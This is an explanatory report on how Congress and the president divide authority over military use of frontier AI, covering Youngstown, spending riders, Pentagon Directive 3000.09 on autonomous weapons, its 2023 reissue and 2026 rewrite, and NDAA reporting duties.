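# Congress, the President and Military Use of Frontier AI: Who Sets the Rules and How Long They Last

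## How Congress and the president share control of military technology

Congress and the president both make rules about how the US armed forces buy and use technology. Congress passes laws, provides the money and demands reports. The president commands the forces and issues the orders that officers and officials work under through the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025). The executive branch has written most of the rules for military use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found that Congress had contributed little beyond "limited reporting requirements and governance structures".

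How a rule ends depends largely on who wrote it. A new president can replace a predecessor's order on the first day in office. A statutory provision stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches its sunset, the date when it lapses unless Congress renews it.

### What the Constitution gives each branch

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and write the rules that govern both services. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members of Congress, collects these clauses and the cases on them in its *Defense Primer* (2025) on Congress's authority. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, so every newly elected House has to vote on the army's money again.

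Courts have interpreted these powers broadly. In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government renegotiate wartime supply contracts, reasoning that the law helped Congress support armies. The same reasoning would probably support a law about what the Pentagon may put in its contracts for AI models.

Article II's grant of military power to the president is much shorter. It makes the president commander in chief but does not define the powers of the post. A companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the president's authority quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought the title made its holder "first general and admiral" and little more. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), the Supreme Court wrote that the president may employ the forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Chief Justice Salmon Chase tried to mark the boundary between the two branches' powers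 in a concurring opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). He wrote that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

Some rules about military technology fall within that exception and others outside it. Deciding whether the army owns a certain weapon is part of raising and supporting an army, but a commander's decision to fire it at a certain building belongs to the conduct of a campaign. A general rule that a person must approve each strike lies somewhere between the two, and nobody has confidently established where the line falls.

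Early precedents favor Congress more than presidents tend to admit. During the limited naval war with France around 1800, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. The president's orders also covered ships sailing *from* French ports, and a navy captain seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* the Supreme Court refused to give effect to the order, though the order might have been valid if Congress had passed no law on the subject. In 1801 Thomas Jefferson sent a squadron against Tripoli but told Congress that he could not go "beyond the line of defense" without its sanction. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl 2026) contrasts Jefferson's deference with the unilateralism of later presidents.

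*Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) describes how the executive and Congress would argue over limits on military AI. The executive would call a limit an intrusion into tactics. Congress would answer that it was making policy about a kind of weapon, and that its power to refuse a weapon includes the power to restrict its use. Deeks and Waxman, law professors who have both advised on national security inside government, think presidents often overstate their exclusive control of tactics. But they found only one law that restricted a president's use of a weapon already in the arsenal, a limit on anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it had any effect. They suggest that Congress would have a stronger legal position if it barred spending on developing a system than if it barred spending on using one.

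### Youngstown and its three categories

Judges deciding how Congress and the president divide power still begin with *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers announced a national strike. Hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute allowed this, and in 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to give presidents such a power. The government relied on "inherent power" and on the president's role as commander in chief. Writing for the Court, Justice Hugo Black rejected both grounds and said that seizing private property to stop a labor dispute was a job for lawmakers.

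Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* has had the longer life. Jackson argued that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, the president's authority is at its maximum, because it adds everything Congress can delegate to whatever the president already holds.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. Events tend to settle the matter, and inaction by Congress invites the president to move.
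3. When the president acts against the will of Congress, that authority is at its "lowest ebb". The president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot touch.

Most military use of frontier AI falls in the zone of twilight, since Congress has set few substantive rules. If a statute forbade a certain use, a president who ignored it would be acting at the lowest ebb of presidential power. The president might still win, and both sides could cite Jackson's opinion. Jackson wrote of the president that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", and that Congress's power to make rules for the forces may reach even command functions to some unknown extent. He also wrote that he would allow the president the "widest latitude of interpretation" when the forces are used against a foreign enemy.

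The scheme remains in use. *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* describes how the Supreme Court applied it in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a dispute over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. The president won against a statute because the president alone has the power to recognize foreign governments. Rice's *The Supreme Court Draws the Line at Trump's Tariffs* recounts a February 2026 ruling against the president, in which the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs, since the power to tax belongs to Congress. The tariff ruling is only modest evidence about military AI, because many people argue that choosing how to strike a target is a command function and nobody argues that about taxing.

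### Signing statements and narrow readings

A president who dislikes part of a bill usually signs it rather than veto the whole bill, and issues a signing statement explaining how the administration will interpret the new law. The statement does not repeal any part of the law, and courts do not have to follow it, but officials can learn from it which provisions their superiors regard as optional.

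In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) on the defense act for fiscal 2026, Trump listed 25 provisions that require the president to give Congress information and reserved a right to withhold material that could harm national security or expose internal deliberations. He read several duties to notify Congress before a military or diplomatic action as applying only when advance notice is "feasible". He answered two provisions that withhold funds until the administration takes certain steps by invoking his "exclusive constitutional authorities as Commander in Chief". The reservation about information matters most for military AI, because Congress has relied mainly on reports to keep track of it.

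An administration can also read a statute so narrowly that it no longer applies. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after sixty days unless Congress authorizes them to continue. In 2025 the second Trump administration began air strikes on boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration reportedly held that the sixty-day limit did not apply, partly because the strikes put no American troops at risk. If that reading stands, it would exempt many operations with unmanned weapons from the limit.

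### Authorizing, appropriating and the ladder of instruments

Congress handles defense through two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy each year and creates or continues programs. It also authorizes amounts of money but does not provide them, so the Pentagon could not spend any of the $883.7 billion authorized in the fiscal 2025 act on the basis of that act alone. The money comes from an appropriations act, which different committees write and which normally covers one fiscal year, starting on 1 October.

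Rules for military AI can appear in either kind of law or in several lesser documents. The list below runs roughly from the places where a rule is hardest to remove to those where it is easiest.

- **Statute.** Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The NDAA is the usual vehicle because Congress passes one every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the process follows a bill from the budget request in February through subcommittees, full committees and the floor. Ending debate in the Senate typically takes 60 votes. Members of both chambers then settle their differences in a conference, whose text neither chamber may amend.
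- **Rider.** A rider is a condition in a spending law, often beginning "none of the funds", that forbids or limits a use of the money. It binds like any statute while it lasts, usually one year.
- **Committee report language.** Committees publish a report alongside each bill, explaining it and often telling the Pentagon to brief them by a certain date. The instruction is not law. Officials mostly comply because the same committee will write next year's bill.
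- **Executive order.** The president instructs the executive branch, normally in public.
- **National security memorandum.** The president instructs the national security agencies, sometimes in secret. President Biden's carry the initials NSM and President Trump's NSPM. Any later president can replace one.
- **Directive.** A directive is a standing internal order of the Pentagon, which its own leadership can change. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is the one that matters most for AI.
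- **Secretary's memo.** The defense secretary signs it and it can take effect the same day.
- **Contract term.** The Pentagon and a company agree to it, and it binds only the two of them.

The ranking is approximate because a rule with more legal authority doesn't always last longer. An appropriations rider overrides any directive that conflicts with it, but the rider can lapse after twelve months while the directive stays in force for a decade.

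### Why members of Congress can rarely sue

A statute remains law even when the executive ignores it, but members of Congress usually cannot sue to enforce it. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Since *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), they have seldom accepted that an individual legislator suffers such an injury when the executive disregards Congress as a body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation*, a congressional plaintiff generally cannot sue merely because the executive is misapplying a statute. The recognized exception, from *Coleman v. Miller*, covers legislators whose votes an illegal act has nullified.

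The D.C. Circuit (2020) ruled against members of Congress who had sued President Trump over foreign payments to his businesses, which they said the Constitution barred without Congress's consent. The members argued that they had no other remedy, because the businesses used no public money that Congress could cut off. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which represented them, reported the court's reasoning that individual members may not assert the interests of the whole legislature. Members suing over military AI would lack even the argument that Congress cannot cut off funding, because military AI runs on public money.

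A vote by a whole chamber to sue would help with standing, but judges may still decline to decide a dispute over military action under the political question doctrine, which leaves some matters to the elected branches. The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank, summed up the courts' advice to Congress as an invitation to use its own tools of oversight, appropriations and legislation.

Members of Congress can sue to enforce a spending rider only in narrow circumstances, as a recent case shows. A rider in the homeland security spending law lets them enter immigration detention facilities without giving notice. In 2025 the immigration agency began demanding notice anyway, and a group of House members sued. The court found that they probably had standing, as Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins ICE obstruction of Congressional visits* reports. The rider gave each member a personal right to enter,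 and the agency had turned them away. A rider on how the Pentagon uses AI would ordinarily give members no such right. The government also argued that the law containing the rider no longer funded the facilities. In March 2026 the judge rejected that defense on the evidence, finding that annual appropriations still paid the officials who made the policy, as Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) describes.

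Private parties with losses of their own do better in court. Businesses that objected to paying the tariffs brought the tariff case, and steel companies brought *Youngstown*. In a dispute over military AI, the most likely plaintiff is a company that sells the model. It would sue to protect its own business, and its interests may not match what Congress wanted.

### Where frontier AI strains the system

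These arrangements developed around ships, aircraft and missiles, which the government specified and then owned. Private firms, by contrast, build frontier models for the general market and sell them with their own usage policies. Rozenshtein observes that nobody would let Lockheed Martin sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, but also that a company may decline to sell on terms it finds objectionable. When the military and a company disagree, they have few established ways to resolve the dispute. DefenseScoop's *Policy gap threatening Pentagon AI innovation pipeline* (2026) points out that ordinary government contracts are not designed to settle disputes over basic rules.

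Another difficulty is that Congress legislates more slowly than AI changes. Work on a defense act starts in February, and the president signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025. Companies release several new models in that time. A statute that regulates a particular model or technique may be out of date when it takes effect, so a rule about what a person must do before a strike should stay relevant longer than a rule about software.

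The same AI model can summarize personnel files and rank targets. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A language model that recommends a target to an officer does not fit that definition. A House subcommittee has tried to describe the missing category, which includes software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Spending riders face a similar problem, because one software license may cover both office work and targeting. Outsiders see little of either use, and DiNapoli (2026) asks in *The End of the Loop* how the constitutional structure can govern "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an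 inherently secretive environment".

### Five questions about durability

Durability here means how likely a rule is to stay in force, and officials to obey it, after control of the White House or Congress changes. Five questions test it:

1. Who can change the rule?
2. By what steps?
3. Does it expire by itself?
4. Who learns of a change or a breach?
5. Who can compel obedience?

Legislation can make a bad rule last. Rozenshtein wants Congress to act because only legislation outlasts both a change of supplier and a change of president, but also wants a future administration to be free to drop a model it distrusts. A badly drafted statute could prevent that.

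Take an invented rule, "a named officer must approve each strike", and put it in four different places.

| Where the rule sits | Who can remove it, and by what steps | Does it expire by itself? | Who learns of a change or breach | Who can compel obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress: a committee or member puts a repeal in a bill; both chambers pass it, usually after 60 senators vote to end debate; the president signs, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | No, unless Congress wrote in a sunset | Everyone learns of a repeal; Congress learns of a breach only through a report, a leak or a hearing | Congress, through money, hearings and confirmations; courts, rarely |
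| Rider | Congress: it leaves the rider out of the next spending act; to remove it sooner, it must pass a new law | Yes, normally when the fiscal year ends | As for a statute, though an omission from a long bill is easy to miss | Congress, and auditors who trace the money |
| Directive | The defense secretary or deputy: staff offices review a draft and one of the two signs it; a memo or waiver can suspend the rule sooner | No, but a review falls due every ten years | Pentagon staff; Congress only if a statute requires notice | The secretary and the president |
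| Contract | The Pentagon and the vendor: both sign an amendment; or the Pentagon ends the contract and buys another model | Yes, when the contract ends | The two parties, and the vendor may not see how the military uses its model | Either party, by suing or by walking away |

The statute is the hardest of the four to remove, but it is also the most open to constitutional objection because it names an officer. In 1860 the attorney general advised President Buchanan that a commander in chief may decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took the same position on a 1996 bill about placing American troops under United Nations command. An 1867 precedent also weakens Congress's position. In an army spending act that year, Congress required the president's orders to pass through the general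 of the army, Ulysses Grant, whom the president could not remove without the Senate's approval. The National Constitution Center concludes that Congress probably violated the commander-in-chief clause.

Deeks and Waxman, however, list duties that Congress has assigned to particular officials without losing the power to do so, such as a certification by the defense secretary before troops leave South Korea. Careful drafting would avoid most of the dispute. The statute could require approval by an officer whom the president or secretary designates and require the Pentagon to record the officer's name. The executive branch would then choose the person, as it says it should. A president could still sign the bill with a statement reserving the right to depart from it.

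The rule in the rider would read something like "none of the funds in this act may pay for a strike that a named officer has not approved". If Congress funds the government by extending last year's act, the rider usually continues, but the rule ends when a new act omits those words. Opponents can therefore wait for it to lapse, and no member has to vote explicitly against human approval. While the rule is in force, officials may look for money from another law, as the immigration agency did.

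Directive 3000.09 does not lapse merely because nobody acts. The Pentagon must review its directives every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise them, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, by someone who helped update the directive in 2023. But a new defense secretary could remove the rule without a vote in Congress or a public announcement.

The contract would apply only to strikes that used that vendor's model, so a commander could avoid the rule by switching software. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has also required "any lawful use" terms, under which a vendor may not restrict military use of its model beyond what the law requires. A vendor could therefore no longer require the named officer in a new contract unless a statute or rider already did.

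## Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for designing, testing and using weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. It bans none of these weapons, but three senior officials must approve some of them twice, before development and again before troops receive them. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, signed its replacement on 25 January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another update.

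### The 2012 text and the 2023 reissue

The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was 15 pages long, and officials interpreted it differently. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, some Pentagon leaders treated the directive's review process as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. The Pentagon amended the text in May 2017, four months into Trump's first term, but only to correct office titles and references.

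The directive came due at the end of 2022 for the ten-year review that every directive faces, and the Pentagon chose to revise it. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the title and the basic design. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the "core of the directive remains unchanged." Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office ran the update, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive grew to 24 pages and added a flowchart, a set of ethical principles for AI and a working group of officials to help the reviewers.

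Some of the smaller edits deserve more attention than that description invites.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman at both stages; the research under secretary joins them before development, the acquisition under secretary before fielding |
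| Who may request a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | The waiver clause no longer protects it, though the services have a separate duty to carry one out |
| Exemption for supervised defensive weapons | Defense of crewed bases and vehicles; the weapon may not select people as targets | Equipment targets only; now includes networked defenses and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
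| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets if its link fails | No such sentence |
| AI | No mention | AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and undergo its own testing |

Dropping the sentence about lost communications probably changed less than it seems to, because a drone that chose its own targets after losing its link would need senior approval under either version. But engineers had an explicit design rule in the 2012 text, and now they have to infer it from the definitions. The 2023 version also softened the standard for testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

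### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target.

- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches would be one.
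- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still do a great deal of the work. It can find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. A "fire and forget" missile belongs here if crews use it so that its seeker is likely to meet only the chosen target.

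The 2012 text wrote "human operator" where the 2023 text has only "operator", but the newer glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Weapons that are autonomous in this sense existed by the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The article also describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage, so a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one because of policy rather than engineering. The directive allows this because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended to" do.

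The phrase "specific target group" is less clear. The glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. An article in Just Security says the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be, and asks whether "any armored vehicle" would qualify. It would not under the 2023 glossary, which excludes general classes of targets and types such as a particular model of tank. The article's other example is harder to resolve. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered. An operator selected that formation, but the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for its members one by one, or who is responsible for a mistake if they do.

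### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure" and "operating state" but deliberately leaves out "appropriate". In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment varies with the setting in which the weapon is used.

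The standard therefore leaves open when a person must exercise judgment and about what. A commander might approve one shot at one truck seen on video, or might decide that a valley holds only enemy vehicles and send in a weapon to destroy any vehicle it finds there for an hour. The 2023 text seems to allow the second kind of decision. Before development, reviewers must verify that the design permits human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", and planning can happen well before a strike. But other clauses require the weapon to finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input, and require everyone involved to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

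Officials often describe the standard as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". Neither the original directive nor the 2023 reissue contains the words "human in the loop" or requires a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same correction before the reissue. If the official described current practice accurately, that practice rests on choices by commanders and program managers, who could change it without amending the directive.

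### The senior review, step by step

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Software that breaks into an enemy network and picks what to attack there therefore needs no approval under the directive, even if no person supervises it. The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover an armed CIA drone, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

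Among the weapons that the directive does cover, four groups skip the senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against equipment;
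4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

These weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training. The program should also document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

Every other autonomous weapon goes to the senior officials. The military service or agency that wants it sends a request to the under secretary for policy. The first approval has to come before "formal development", which for the largest programs begins at a decision point called Milestone B and for others after a preliminary design review. Early research and experiments need no approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They verify that:

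- the design allows appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- the design keeps failures, and the harm they do, to a minimum;
- plans exist for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon;
- any AI will follow the Pentagon's ethical principles;
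- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The second approval comes before fielding, which means putting a weapon into operational use, even as a prototype. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. Testing must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators must have training and an interface they can understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also have had a full legal review, and there must be a way to monitor it after fielding for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures. A weapon the Pentagon develops and then fields needs both approvals. One that a company has already finished at its own expense would seem to need only the second.

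In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in these reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The directive does not define that phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to publish it. Human Rights Watch has called for tighter limits on waivers. Congress has since addressed the reporting of autonomous weapons waivers in the fiscal 2026 defense act, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

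A waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. The sentence on human judgment, the testing rules and the services' duty to obtain a legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply, but no senior official is required to verify that the services have complied.

### A drone that picks its own targets

Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that flies to a square area ten miles on a side, searches for enemy rocket launchers and strikes any it recognizes. A soldier launches it and has no further role. The directive's flowchart contains the following questions.

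1. Have senior officials already approved a weapon that is not substantially different, or is the drone only for semi-autonomous use? No. The design is new, and the drone selects the launchers. The Army cannot call "rocket launchers" a specific target group, because they are a type of target.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends bases or crewed vehicles by hitting equipment? No. It goes out to attack, and nobody supervises it.
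3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels under supervision? No.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No. It carries a warhead.

The drone therefore needs the senior review. Before development, the officials would presumably want to know what the drone does if wind carries it outside the square, and how it tells a launcher from a civilian truck with pipes on its roof. Before fielding, they would want test results on both. If they refuse approval, the flowchart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system.

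The Army could avoid the review by changing the design. If the drone sent back a picture of each launcher and waited for a soldier to select it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt, though the hardware and most of the software might be identical. If a later update let the drone proceed without the soldier, the weapon would become autonomous and the review would apply. A commander could not make that change alone, because the directive requires specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt categories. The Army also could not simply add fuel trucks to an approved drone's target list if the new targets "substantially differ" from those the officials had considered.

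The procedure depends on the program office describing its own weapon accurately. The working group will advise on whether a system needs review, but only if the sponsor asks.

### Planning tools and target lists

The military already uses language models close to the decision to strike. NOTUS reports that in the war in Iran, systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT could help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

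A model that only gives officers a list of targets is not a weapon under the directive, so the testing rules, the interface rules and the senior review do not apply to it. If engineers built the same model into a weapon to point out or rank targets for its crew, the design and testing rules would apply, but the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. There would be a strong case for calling the whole arrangement an autonomous weapon only if the model's list went straight to the munitions, with no person selecting from it. Even then, a program office might argue that the model and the munitions were separate systems.

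The glossary gives some support for a wider reading of the directive. The 2012 version defined "target selection" as the determination that forces would engage a target. The 2023 version defines it as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which comes close to describing what a model does when it generates a list of targets. If an officer approves eighty names in ten minutes, it is fair to ask whether the officer or the software selected them. But the definition matters only for weapon systems, so this argument fails for a tool that is separate from any weapon.

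This gap matters in practice. Early in the Iran war, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever the cause, Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to test planning software for that kind of mistake. Just Security expects the problem to grow as companies sell "agentic" systems that plan and carry out several steps, because autonomy may come to lie more in the network connecting weapons than in any one weapon. The article recommends that the update place such systems in a category. The drafters could also apply the testing rules to software that recommends targets without classifying it as a weapon. They would then not have to stretch a definition that works tolerably well for drones and missiles.

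### The critics and the drafters

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 text an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The group and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon had clarified the review to get weapons approved faster.

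Horowitz acknowledged to reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but "lays out requirements". He has defended this approach as responsible. On this view, a weapon that fails or hits the wrong people is useless to a commander, so the Pentagon should demand evidence that it works and let senior officials judge the rest. Human Rights Watch doubts that testing can answer the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, so more precise drafting would not settle the disagreement.

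The Pentagon has withheld the evidence that might settle whether the review works. CSIS called the process "incredibly rigorous", but according to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it in 2019. In January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems. That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Perhaps few programs had reached the point of needing approval, or perhaps officials had approved some in secret. Sponsors may also have designed their weapons to stay exempt, which would mean that the directive was having an effect.

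In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Such lapses can also bear on compliance with the 2023 directive, because it incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

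### Why it survived three changes of president

Any defense secretary since 2012 could have rewritten the directive, but its basic approach stayed the same through the transitions from Obama to Trump in 2017, Trump to Biden in 2021 and Biden to Trump in 2025.

The directive has most likely lasted because administrations gave up little by keeping it. It prohibits nothing, so no administration had to repeal it to build a weapon it wanted. It leaves the central standard undefined, so each administration could apply its own idea of appropriate judgment, and a waiver was available for emergencies. The armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons that hit their intended targets, as Horowitz argued again in 2026 when he told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the coming update. Officials also find the directive useful when asked whether the Pentagon is building killer robots,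 as the June 2026 statement to NOTUS showed. Rewriting it takes staff time and attracts attention.

This history is only weak evidence that the directive would survive a secretary who found it inconvenient. Few programs seem to have come up against its limits until about 2022, and the first full revision loosened several provisions. The record suggests that the Pentagon keeps rules that leave it discretion. A stricter directive, such as one requiring a person to approve each strike, would have given each new administration more reason to change it.

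### The 2026 rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and called for a review every year after that. The update was to account for fast-changing AI and ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum did not specify which definitions or approvals should change.

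Some members of Congress were uneasy. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering. He had received no answer when NOTUS published its article. He told NOTUS that removing people from the decision to kill "makes it easier for you to go to war".

As of early December 2026, the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive, and there appear to be no press reports of an update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update and kept it internal. Keeping it internal would be a departure, since the Pentagon cleared both the 2023 text and the version before it for public release.

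Planning for autonomous weapons has gone ahead in the meantime. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set deadlines for creating the command, which is meant to start operating by October 2027. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns Directive 3000.09. The command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

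A yearly review would also change how long the directive's wording can be expected to last. Under the ten-year cycle, officials could leave the text alone for most of a decade. With an annual review, they would have to decide every year whether to change it, and each time they could adjust a definition without much notice.

The defense secretary or deputy secretary can change the directive by signing a new version, on their own initiative or on the president's order. The deputy can also waive the senior review for a particular weapon. The directive does not expire on its own, and Congress learns of changes and waivers only to the extent that the Pentagon follows the reporting requirements in recent defense acts. Nobody outside the executive branch can enforce the directive itself.

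## What the defense acts for fiscal 2024 to 2026 require

Congress has left the wording of Directive 3000.09 to the Pentagon, but each of the defense acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 requires the Pentagon to report about the directive to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). The fiscal 2026 act also covers AI more broadly, with nearly two dozen AI provisions by the count of Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Among other things, Congress created three temporary bodies to test AI, plan for it and spread its use. It also ordered security rules for companies that supply AI and banned products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

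### Three duties to report on Directive 3000.09

In June 2023, five months after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, Representative Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed requiring a briefing for Congress on any further change. His amendment, one of a batch that the subcommittee took up together in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), became section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act. Within 30 days after modifying the directive, the defense secretary must brief the committees on what changed and why, according to the text in *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

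The secretary can therefore change the directive first and explain afterwards. The lawmakers who settled the final act were not hostile to autonomous weapons. In discussing another provision, which they dropped, they wrote that the use of autonomy "will grow more essential and widespread in the years to come" (Vincent 2023, *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*). This suggests that they mainly wanted to keep track of changes to the directive.

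A briefing about the directive's wording reveals nothing about individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes the Pentagon's silence about its weapon reviews as the background to section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act. Under section 1066 the secretary must send the committees an annual report, the first by 31 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* calls for four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

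- those that senior officials have approved for use, with dates;
- those that received a waiver of the senior review, with dates;
- those now under review;
- those that failed to win approval.

Congress titled the section "Reports on approval and deployment", but the lists do not have to show where the military has sent a weapon, how many it owns or whether anyone has fired one. Congress also left "lethal" undefined, so an office that builds a drone to destroy radars could perhaps argue that the drone is not lethal.

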